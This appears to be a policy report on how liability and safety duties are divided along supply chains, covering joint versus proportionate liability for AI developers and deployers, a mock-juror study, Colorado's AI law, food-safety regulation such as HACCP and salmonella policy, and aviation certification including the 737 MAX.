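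| Joint and several, with the developer covering the deployer's share | $1m | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Proportionate | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Threshold of 50% or 51% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The first row divides the missing $500,000 in the ratio 30 to 20. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), American law usually divides an insolvent party's share this way, in proportion to fault rather than equally. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), for example, a California court raised two solvent parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Some states that generally use proportionate liability, such as Connecticut and Oregon, also reallocate shares that a claimant can't collect, though Oregon exempts some defendants.

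The threshold rule doesn't help the affected person here because the only party that could reach the threshold has no money. If the developer had gone bankrupt instead, she would recover $700,000 under a 51% threshold and the full $1m under a 50% threshold, because the deployer would then also have to cover the developer's share. A one-point difference in the threshold would change her recovery by $300,000, although no jury can measure fault that precisely.

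These figures assume that she wins against all three parties. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, consider a $100 claim against two equally culpable defendants, with an independent 50% chance of winning against each. Under proportionate liability, the claimant expects to recover $50. Under joint liability, she recovers everything unless she loses to both, so she expects $75. The higher amount seems fair if both defendants were at fault and the evidence is hard to get, as it may be when a developer holds the test results. It is less fair if there is real doubt about whether they did anything wrong.

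Joint liability is also hard on the less culpable defendant. If the shares of fault are 25% and 75%, the expected payments are $31.25 and $43.75. The less culpable defendant has a third of the other's fault but expects to pay about 70% as much, because it sometimes loses alone and pays the whole $100.

Joint liability also protects the claimant less against bankruptcy than it appears to in the table. If one of the two equally culpable defendants has no money, her expected recovery falls from $75 to $50, because she may win only against the defendant who can't pay.

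### Why sharing a loss can weaken care

The way courts divide losses also affects how careful people are. Kornhauser and Revesz model two firms that dump waste in the same landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. Suppose, for example, that the damage in millions of dollars is the square of the total number of loads, and that each firm gains $10m from its first load and $4.5m from its second. With one load each, the damage is $4m. If one firm adds a second load, the damage rises by $5m to $9m, so society loses $0.5m overall.

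Suppose the firms are strictly liable and divide the damage in proportion to how much each has dumped. If each dumps one load, each pays $2m. A firm that dumps a second load pays two-thirds of $9m, or $6m. Its bill rises by $4m, less than the $4.5m it gains, so it dumps the load. The other firm now pays $3m instead of $2m, although it has done nothing different. Because part of the cost of one firm's decision falls on the other, the two firms together dump too much. Joint liability does not change this as long as both firms can pay.

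A possible remedy, which Kornhauser and Revesz attribute to Miceli and Segerson, is to charge each firm for all the damage that its own waste adds. With one load apiece, each firm would pay $3m, because two loads cause $4m of damage and one causes $1m. Together they would pay $6m for $4m of damage, so somebody would have to decide what to do with the extra $2m.

A negligence standard can solve the problem without collecting more than the damage. Suppose a court considers it careless to dump more than one load, and makes careless firms pay only for the damage that due care would have prevented. With joint liability, the reasoning goes as follows:

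1. If one firm dumps a single load, the other would be solely responsible for the damage from a second. It would pay $5m for a load worth $4.5m, so it doesn't dump it.
2. If both firms dump two loads, the damage rises from $4m to $16m. The extra $12m is more than the $9m that the two extra loads are worth. However the court divides it, at least one firm pays more than it gained and would have done better to take care.
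3. The only stable outcome is that both firms take care.

Under the proportionate rule in Kornhauser and Revesz's model, the court attributes a third of the extra $5m to the careful firm, which owes nothing because it was not negligent. The careless firm pays only the other $3.3m, so it dumps the second load and the first step fails. This is because the court divides the damage in proportion to the waste each firm dumped, not by fault. A court that divides by fault assigns no share to a careful party, so a single careless party owes everything even under proportionate liability.

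Suppose the developer in the $1m example could have prevented the whole loss for $400,000. If it is strictly liable for a fixed 30%, preventing the loss saves it only $300,000, so it won't spend the money. If it is liable for negligence and the others were careful, it owes the full $1m and has good reason to spend the $400,000. But negligence liability has this effect only if the court can tell that a careful developer would have spent the money, which is often hard with AI.

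The effect of sharing liability also depends on how the parties' precautions interact. Guttel, a scholar of law and economics, notes that when one party's precautions make another's less useful, each may hope that the others will act, or that liability will be spread thinly enough for its own share to cost less than taking care. A developer's repair and a deployer's filter interact this way when they catch the same errors. When precautions make each other more useful, as when a developer's list of known faults improves a deployer's filter, shared liability can lead the parties to spend too much on care.

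If the deployer is bankrupt, liability cannot deter it, and joint liability makes the remaining parties pay its share. This gives a rich developer a stronger reason to be careful but may weaken a poor one's. Suppose a developer with $400,000 in assets faces an $800,000 bill under joint liability. It would gain nothing by reducing the bill to $600,000, because it would still lose everything. If it owed only $300,000 under proportionate liability, it would still benefit from reducing the harm. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better at encouraging care.

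### How mock jurors divide the blame

In the $1m example, the jury's percentages are given. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on how people might arrive at such percentages when an AI system is involved. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's data.

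In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the third phase, participants learned some of the legal rules that turn fault into compensation, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed who would owe what.

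About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the accident. Thinking of everyday AI systems as having minds made little difference to whether they blamed the system.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 cases. Whether the AI's share of the blame later moved to the wrong party depends on who should have taken it on. Suppose a participant assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer should answer for the AI as an employer answers for an employee, the deployer's share should rise to 55%. By that measure, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's blame in 73% of cases. If instead all three shares should grow in proportion, they would rise to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. By that measure, the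 victim or the user took on more than their proportional share in 27% of cases.

One participant who started with those figures then assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. Removing the AI had made the deployer look better. For a $1m loss, a victim who is 25% at fault typically recovers $150,000 less than one who is 10% at fault. In states that bar any claimant who was at fault, the victim would recover nothing in either case.

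The 73% figure is hard to interpret. In two of the four accidents, the researchers deliberately gave the deployer no part in causing the harm, so participants could reasonably have moved the AI's blame to someone else. The 27% figure avoids most of this problem, but it represents only 26 cases. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new, so some of the shifts in blame may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, the user gained blame somewhat more often than the victim, which fits Elish's worry about moral crumple zones.

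The participants also read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The experiment treated the developer and the deployer as one company, which is a more serious limit for AI supply chains. It therefore can't show whether jurors would blame the company that trained the model or the one whose name is on the product. Nguyen and colleagues argue that two corporations can settle their shares by contract, but a contract doesn't help the affected person if it leaves the loss with a company that cannot pay.

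Learning the legal rules changed few verdicts. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that determined who would pay, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that saw rules without thresholds. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave essentially the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that legislatures could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. Their evidence is rather weak. For joint liability with a 51% threshold, the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in verdicts favouring the victim to a rise of about 15 percentage points. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether any party was unable to pay, which is when jurors would be most tempted to invent fault. And joint liability cannot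 recover money that the victim loses because jurors assigned the AI's share of the fault to her.

### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decision-making, SB 26-189, courts hearing discrimination lawsuits must divide responsibility between a tool's developer and its "deployer", such as a bank that used it, according to their relative fault. The rule applies when the tool materially influenced a decision about, for example, someone's job or loan. It creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits.

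A developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a company sells software only for ranking job applicants and a landlord uses it to choose tenants, the company is not liable under the section for the resulting discrimination. This rule reflects the idea that a party should answer for uses it can foresee and influence, but it may be too lenient on a developer that knows its customers regularly misuse the tool.

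The law also generally voids contract terms that shift a firm's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other firm. Otherwise, a large developer could require every small customer to reimburse it, whatever shares the court had found. An exception can protect a developer if the customer used the tool in an unapproved way and the developer had met its disclosure duties. Both firms may still insure themselves.

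The rule does not settle what happens when one of the firms at fault is bankrupt. If a court finds the developer 40% at fault and a bankrupt lender 60%, existing law decides whether the loan applicant can collect the lender's share from the developer. A legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

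### Joint liability for small firms

The main argument for joint liability is that an innocent person should not bear a loss because one of the firms that harmed her has no money. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes one wrongdoer as insuring another. Joint liability can also be used selectively. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability for negligence, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that both states allow joint liability for certain kinds of pollution.

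Small firms have good reason to object to joint liability. In the $1m example, a small business that used the system and was 20% at fault would pay $200,000 under proportionate liability. Under joint liability, it could pay $400,000 if the deployer were bankrupt, and $1m if the developer were bankrupt too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal might slow innovation by small developers and deployers. They believe stronger incentives for safety would justify the slowdown, but they do not estimate the size of either effect.

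The case for joint liability is stronger when a firm can influence whether its partners are able to pay. A developer that sells access to its model can require deployers to carry insurance and refuse customers that don't. A small user has no such power over a developer. A legislature could therefore make developers and deployers jointly liable while limiting small users to their own share. If the deployer were bankrupt, the developer would pay $800,000 and the user $200,000, and the affected person would recover her full loss. If the developer were bankrupt too, she would recover only $200,000 unless the law had required the developer or the deployer to buy insurance.

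The developer was careless and chose to do business with the deployer, while the affected person did neither. That is a reason to charge the developer $800,000, though it may still seem unfair when the developer was only 30% at fault. This reason is weaker for a developer that releases its model's weights, because it may not know who its deployers are and so can't ask them to buy insurance.

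## Food safety: each business answers for its own step

Food law makes each business control the hazards at its own step in the chain. This divides the work of preventing harm, in addition to the liability rules that divide losses afterwards. Most businesses control their hazards through hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method that the Pillsbury Company developed in the 1960s, with NASA and the US Army, to protect astronauts from food poisoning. Testing finished meals could not guarantee their safety, because a test destroys the food, so a manufacturer can test only a sample. Pillsbury instead identified and controlled the points in production where something could go wrong.

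### Ground beef from slaughter to kitchen

Healthy cattle can carry the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 in their guts, and dung on the hide can reach the meat during skinning. In people it can cause bloody diarrhoea and, mostly in young children, kidney failure. A slaughterhouse might apply HACCP's seven principles to it like this (the numerical limits are invented):

| Principle | At the slaughterhouse |
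| --- | --- |
| 1. Analyse the hazards | *E. coli* may spread from the hide or gut to the carcass |
| 2. Find the critical control points, the steps where control is essential | Treating each carcass with hot water |
| 3. Set critical limits | At least 85°C for at least ten seconds |
| 4. Monitor | A worker reads the thermometer every hour |
| 5. Correct failures | Hold and re-treat every carcass since the last good reading, then repair the heater |
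| 6. Verify that the plan works | Check the thermometer's accuracy and test some carcasses for bacteria |
| 7. Keep records | Log the readings, repairs and test results |

If the plant handles 300 carcasses an hour and takes hourly readings, one bad reading puts up to 300 carcasses in doubt, so more frequent monitoring may pay for itself. The plant also needs evidence for its limits. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that inspects meat and poultry, says in its *Constituent Update* (2026) that a company must have scientific support for a treatment and then show that its own plant can carry it out.

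Hot water reduces the bacteria but does not reliably remove all of them. The next business, the grinder, cannot kill the rest without cooking the beef. It also mixes meat from many animals, so one contaminated carcass can contaminate a large batch. The grinder's plan therefore depends on buying meat that the slaughterhouse has treated and tested, testing some of it again, and keeping it cold. The shop must also keep the beef cold.

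Cooking the beef to 71°C (160°F) all the way through kills the bacteria, so the most effective control is the last step. Regulators can inspect restaurants, and the 2026 edition of the Food Code, a model for state and local rules, would have food establishments keep a written food safety management system, according to DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026). But nobody inspects home kitchens or asks for their temperature records.

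### What businesses owe one another

Article 17 of the EU's Regulation 178/2002 requires food businesses to ensure and verify that food meets the legal requirements relevant to their activities, at every stage "within the businesses under their control". A company that grinds beef is therefore responsible for the meat it buys and puts through its own machines, but not for how a slaughterhouse skins cattle. Governments have a separate duty to inspect and enforce.

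American law specifies how food companies must check their suppliers. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, a peanut butter maker that relies on its supplier to kill salmonella must approve that supplier and verify its work. If the hazard could cause serious illness or death, this normally means a yearly audit of the supplier's plant. The act covers most foods other than meat and poultry, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it.

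A firm can also leave a hazard for its customer to control. It may sell raw peanuts without killing the salmonella if it discloses this in its documents and the customer promises in writing to kill it. In 2018 the FDA said it would not enforce the written-promise requirement for the time being, so the arrangement relies mainly on the disclosure.

When prevention fails, businesses have to trace the unsafe food. Article 18 of the EU regulation requires each business to know who supplied it and which businesses it supplied. Under Article 19, a business with reason to believe that food it has sold is unsafe must withdraw it and tell the authorities. If the food may have reached consumers, the business must tell them too, and recall the food if nothing else will protect them. In the US, the FDA can order a recall, while FSIS can only request one. But FSIS can seize the meat or withdraw its inspectors,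 and a plant cannot operate without them.

A recall of dry milk powder in April 2026 shows how an ingredient can pass through several businesses. The FDA found that several meat and poultry plants had received ingredients made with the powder. FSIS (2026) warned the public about those plants' products and expected to find more.

The United States has been slow to require better records. Mondaq's *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions* (2026) reports that the FDA has proposed delaying its stricter tracing rule for certain foods until July 2028. DLA Piper reports that in October 2026 the FDA proposed not to enforce the rule against restaurants and shops with yearly food sales between $250,000 and $1m. This would spare small businesses some paperwork, but would leave a gap in the records at the end of the supply chain, where investigators usually start.

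### Relying on the cook

Because cooking kills the bacteria, producers can argue that safety is the cook's job. In 1971 the American Public Health Association asked the USDA to put warnings about bacteria on raw meat and poultry, which carried labels such as "U.S. Inspected for Wholesomeness". The department refused, replying that consumers know raw meat is not sterile and that salmonella was best handled in the kitchen, "where all contributing factors converge". In effect, the department considered the cook the party who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

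The association sued and lost in *American Public Health Association v. Butz* (D.C. Circuit, 1974). The case depended partly on when meat is legally "adulterated" and so barred from sale. Meat is adulterated if it contains an added substance that *may* make it harmful, or enough of a substance that was not added to make it *ordinarily* harmful. The majority thought that salmonella was inherent in meat, and that it did not ordinarily hurt anyone because "American housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid".

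Judge Spottswood Robinson dissented because this was a factual claim that the record contradicted. In a government survey, only 26% of people knew what salmonella was, and 39% thought inspectors checked meat for it. Salmonella was making more than two million Americans ill each year. Robinson wanted a trial to establish what consumers understood. Judge Harold Leventhal voted against rehearing the case but left open the possibility of a new challenge if the department's plan to educate consumers proved inadequate.

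The association wanted a label, which did not depend on examining each bird under a microscope. The majority was right that such examination was impractical, since an inspector might see more than 10,000 birds in a day. Cooks had the meat, enough time and full control of their ovens, but many did not know how to handle the meat safely. The department could have printed instructions on the packet. Safe-handling instructions became compulsory about twenty years later, according to Food Safety News' *The Fallacy of APHA vs Butz on the Salmonella Situation*.

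### Why the duty moved for *E. coli*

Undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain infected more than 700 people with *E. coli* O157:H7 in late 1992 and early 1993, and four children died. In September 1994 the head of FSIS, Michael Taylor, announced that the agency would treat raw ground beef containing the bacterium as adulterated. Supermarkets and meat companies sued, and a federal court in Texas ruled for the agency in *Texas Food Industry Association v. Espy* (1994).

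The court accepted evidence that many Americans consider a hamburger properly cooked when it is rare or medium. Contaminated beef cooked that way can kill, so the bacterium made meat harmful even when people cooked it the way they thought was right. The wording of the law was the same as in *Butz*, but many people undercook hamburgers, and a very small amount of this bacterium can make someone seriously ill.

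An invented example shows how much the facts about cooks matter. A plant sells ten million burgers a year, of which 10,000 are contaminated. Half of the contaminated burgers that people undercook make someone ill, at an average cost of $5,000. The plant could remove 90% of the contamination for $1m a year. If people undercook 2% of burgers, removing it prevents 90 illnesses, worth $450,000, so relying on cooks is cheaper. If they undercook 20%, it prevents 900 illnesses, worth $4.5m, so the plant should remove it.

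FSIS later extended the ban to whole cuts that a business will process into products such as ground beef, and then to six related strains. Grinding spreads these bacteria through the meat. A steak sold whole can still legally carry them, because they stay on its surface, where searing kills them.

The court in *Butz* made it hard for FSIS to act against salmonella in the same way. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a grinder that had repeatedly failed the agency's salmonella tests argued that the bacteria had arrived in the meat it bought. The Fifth Circuit ruled that FSIS could not shut the plant because of those tests, since the results might reflect the supplier's hygiene rather than the grinder's. The ruling took the idea that each business answers for its own step too far, because the grinder could have chosen cleaner suppliers and its customers could not.

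Butz's reasoning also affects compensation. In *Craten v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2018), a federal court in Arizona rejected several claims over contaminated chicken because proper cooking kills salmonella, according to a passage from the court quoted in FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024). But a negligence claim reached a jury, which put 30% of the fault on the company and 70% on the sick child's family.

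### Salmonella policy in 2026

FSIS found one product for which it could no longer rely on the cook, raw breaded chicken stuffed with ingredients such as cheese. Manufacturers usually heat it just enough to set the coating, so it looks cooked. Outbreak investigations and consumer research showed that people often fail to cook it through, even with instructions on the label. In 2024 the agency declared the product adulterated if it contains at least one colony-forming unit of salmonella (roughly, one bacterium that can multiply) per gram.

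The agency argued that salmonella legally counts as an "added" substance because processing spreads it into muscle, where it does not normally live. It also argued that the product is ordinarily harmful because of how people cook it. Industry groups disputed both arguments, citing *Butz* and studies that they said found salmonella naturally present in muscle. The cooking argument is stronger because it does not depend on how the bacteria got there.

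FSIS has never enforced the decision. It was due to start testing in November 2025 but postponed this because the available tests had produced false positives, according to its *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025). *USDA Indefinitely Delays Enforcement of Salmonella as Adulterant* (Henderson, 2025) describes the delay as indefinite. False positives are a problem because one result can make a batch unsaleable. But the agency had once judged the test methods adequate, and in June 2026 the advocacy group Consumer Reports asked it to release its information about those methods, according to The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* (2026).

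In August 2024 FSIS proposed a broader rule that would have banned the sale of raw chicken and some turkey products with salmonella above certain levels. The USDA withdrew the proposal in April 2025, arguing that it burdened businesses and consumers and did not tackle salmonella effectively (IBTimes UK's *Nearly 19 Million Eggs Recalled Over Salmonella* (2026)). The National Chicken Council claimed that the rule would have raised costs with no meaningful benefit to health.

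The agency's figures give this some support. Salon's *USDA unveils new proposal that aims to crack down on Salmonella contamination* (2024) quotes an estimate of $12.9m a year in benefits from prevented illness. Consumer Reports puts salmonella infections at about 1.35 million a year and attributes nearly a fifth to chicken and turkey. The benefit is therefore only about $50 per poultry-related infection, so FSIS evidently expected to prevent a small share of them. That is a reason to doubt this design, but it doesn't show that cooks can do better.

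In June 2026 FSIS started a voluntary pilot for poultry plants. Plants that join must either measure salmonella at several points in their process or include a validated control for it in their HACCP plans. The agency will judge their results over periods starting at 13 weeks instead of the usual 52, and may use what it learns to change the rules (Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (2026)). For now, American companies can generally sell raw chicken that contains salmonella, so the cook has to kill it.

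The EU gives producers more of the responsibility for preventing salmonella illness. Since 2011 it has barred the sale of fresh poultry meat if a 25-gram sample contains either of the two salmonella types that cause most human illness. The EU's general food law also requires authorities to consider normal conditions of use and the information on the label when deciding whether a food is unsafe. Much the same question divided the judges in *Butz*, but the EU did not treat proper cooking as a reason to allow the sale of poultry containing these salmonella types.

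### The Peanut Corporation of America

At the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA), the people best placed to prevent an outbreak knew about the danger. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella from its plant in Blakely, Georgia, sickened at least 714 people, nine of whom died. PCA had given customers false certificates and shipped peanut products that had tested positive for salmonella. When an employee told PCA's president, Stewart Parnell, that test results for one shipment were late, he answered "just ship it". A jury convicted him of fraud and other crimes in 2014, and he received a 28-year prison sentence.

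PCA supplied other manufacturers, and the outbreak led about 360 companies to recall more than 3,900 products. Many of these companies had trusted PCA's certificates and a private audit that rated its Blakely plant "superior" in 2008. PCA had paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. Nestlé sent its own inspectors to PCA plants in 2002 and 2006, and both times decided not to buy. A customer that inspected the plants could therefore have discovered how badly the company was run, even if it could not have known about the forged results.

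PCA soon went bankrupt, so the threat of paying for the harm did little to deter it. Its customers had more to lose, which is a good reason for the law to make them check their suppliers.

### Jensen Farms

In 2011, cantaloupes grown by two brothers in Colorado, Eric and Ryan Jensen, infected 147 people across 28 states with listeria, a bacterium that is especially dangerous to old people and pregnant women. At least 33 died. Nobody could have expected customers to kill the listeria by cooking the melons, as they would kill salmonella by cooking chicken.

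A private auditor had inspected the packing plant in July, days before the first illnesses, and given it 96 points out of 100. According to congressional investigators, a previous auditor had worried in 2010 about the plant's recirculated wash water. The brothers replaced that system with equipment designed for potatoes, which washed the melons in fresh water without disinfectant. The July auditor noted the lack of disinfectant but took no points off, because FDA guidance only recommended it and no regulation required it.

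The farm had paid for this audit too, and the auditing company had passed the work to a subcontractor. An auditor paid by the farm has some reason to be lenient, because a farm that fails can hire someone else next year. Another problem was that the auditor scored the farm against a checklist, whereas HACCP would have required someone to ask what could contaminate a melon on this equipment and what would stop it. The shops that wanted a certificate, the auditor who issued it and the brothers who relied on it could each think that someone else had answered those questions.

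The Jensens pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received five years' probation, including six months of home detention. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the Jensens knew about the listeria.

### When executives answer personally

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Park* (1975) that executives can be criminally liable for food safety violations they had the power to prevent. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and found more when they returned months later. Park said he had delegated the matter to people he trusted, but the jury convicted him and he was fined $250.

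The court upheld the conviction. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. It did not have to show that he had intended the violation or known of it. An executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent a violation. Park's case was weak because the FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, so he had reason to doubt the people he was relying on.

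The rule makes it harder for a company to let a warehouse manager take all the blame for a problem that only head office has the budget to fix. It can also punish someone who meets few of the usual conditions for moral blame. That mattered little when the penalty was $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose Iowa egg company had caused a large salmonella outbreak. The DeCosters had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge found that they had known or should have known about poor conditions at the farms. That makes their sentences much easier to defend than a jail term for an executive who had no warning.

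### Whether HACCP reduces illness

The United States required HACCP in meat and poultry plants in stages between 1998 and 2000. In the first year's tests of large plants, FSIS found salmonella on 10.9% of chickens, compared with 20% in surveys before the rule. The figure for ground beef fell from 7.5% to 4.8%. The two sets of samples were not strictly comparable, and the rule also introduced salmonella targets, so HACCP plans may not account for all of the decline.

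The evidence that HACCP reduced illness is weaker. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that between 1996 and 2001, salmonella infections fell by 15% and campylobacter infections by 27% in the areas it monitored closely. There was no control group, so the declines could be due to HACCP, better cooking, safer eggs or chance. The progress against salmonella also seems not to have lasted. Michael Hansen, a scientist at Consumer Reports, said in 2026 that infections from poultry had increased steadily over the past decade.

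The results for *E. coli* were more encouraging. In 2002 FSIS told beef plants to reconsider their HACCP plans because evidence showed that O157:H7 was more common than they had assumed. The share of ground beef samples that tested positive fell from about 0.8% that year to about 0.2% in 2004, and human infections fell from roughly 1.7 to 0.9 per 100,000. The timing and the drop in contamination are both consistent with the plants' changes having reduced infections. But infections had risen again to about 1.3 per 100,000 by 2006, when contaminated spinach and lettuce caused large outbreaks that no beef plant could have prevented.

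Minor and Parrett (2017) studied a narrower rule, which required HACCP for fruit and vegetable juice from 2002. They estimated from outbreak records that it prevented 462 to 508 reported illnesses a year. The FDA had predicted at least 6,000, but its figure included the many illnesses that go unreported. Juice is also an easy case for HACCP, because a producer can pasteurise it and the customer then doesn't have to do anything to make it safe.

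The best evidence for moving a duty from cooks to producers comes from New Zealand, which had one of the world's highest rates of campylobacter infection. Poultry companies improved their hygiene from 2006, and in 2008 the government set compulsory limits on contamination at processing plants. Sears and colleagues (2011) found that reported infections fell from an average of 354 per 100,000 people in 2002–2006 to 162 in 2008, a drop of 54%. This was also a before-and-after study, but hospital admissions fell as well, and genetic typing showed that most of the decline was in strains associated with poultry. The changes in the poultry industry are a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in cooking.

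## Aviation: duties of manufacturers, airlines and regulators

Unlike a cook, who can make contaminated chicken safe by heating it thoroughly, a passenger can do almost nothing about a badly designed aircraft. Aviation law therefore puts the duties on professionals. In the United States, a manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets its safety rules before the agency approves it. The airline must maintain each aircraft and train its pilots. The captain has the final say over a flight and must refuse an aircraft that is unfit to fly.

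An aircraft manufacturer remains responsible for its design for as long as airlines fly it, unlike a slaughterhouse, which mostly answers for its own step in the supply chain. Suppose mechanics at several airlines find cracks in the same bracket. The airlines report them, and the manufacturer works out the cause and designs a stronger bracket. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, an order that requires each airline to fit the new bracket by a deadline or stop flying the aircraft. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a repair, the FAA can ground the whole fleet.

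### Why manufacturers' own employees certify aircraft

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, and the engineers who designed it know it better than any official. Congress therefore allows the agency to delegate certification work. Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company such as Boeing, and selected employees, whom Boeing still pays, decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design comply with the rules.

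*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) is the most detailed account of how the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries also delegate. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself.

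Delegation gives the work to the people who know most, in line with this report's principle, but their employer loses money if they find a problem. The auditors paid by the Peanut Corporation of America and Jensen Farms had a similar conflict of interest. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

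The FAA also has to know a design well enough to decide which parts of its certification are safe to delegate. It originally delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. When a system becomes more dangerous during development, the FAA can take the work back only if somebody tells it about the change.

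### What each party knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner the FAA first approved in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one. If the pilot countered the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

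On 29 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and that aircraft also crashed, killing 157 people.

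The House committee's findings show how unevenly the parties shared the relevant knowledge before the first crash:

| Party | What it knew | What it did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing | MCAS relied on one sensor; a test pilot had reacted to it dangerously slowly; an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet | How airline crews would respond to MCAS amid several alarms |
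| FAA | MCAS existed | Officials who let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know Boeing had made it more powerful |
| Airlines | Pilots of the previous 737 needed only a short computer course | The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work |
| Pilots | The standard procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself | In most cases, that MCAS existed |

Boeing had financial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200m on that order. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA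 agreed to the plan.

In March 2016, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds and gave it more power to move the tail. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing's knowledge was also scattered among its employees. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had the authority to change the design and approved the more powerful version. He later told the committee he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. A court would still treat all of this as Boeing's knowledge.

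In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. If the risk were steady over 30 years, 15 crashes would mean roughly a one in five chance of a crash in any five months, though the chance would be lower at first, while few aircraft were in service. An estimate spread over decades can hide this short-term risk and make a delay of a few months look tolerable. China, the EU and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019.

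### How fast pilots would react

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls and correct the tail's position at once. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure that includes cutting power to the tail's motor with two switches. Boeing therefore classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines how reliable the equipment must be, so Boeing's optimistic assumption about pilots also lowered the standard for the software and its sensors.

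These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's own guidance, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says the reaction time in the guidance is four seconds. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

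Boeing's tests also left out much of what makes the emergency confusing, because they simulated the movement of the tail but not the faulty sensor that causes it. In a real aircraft, the fault also causes the captain's control column to shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments to show different speeds and altitudes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the crew.

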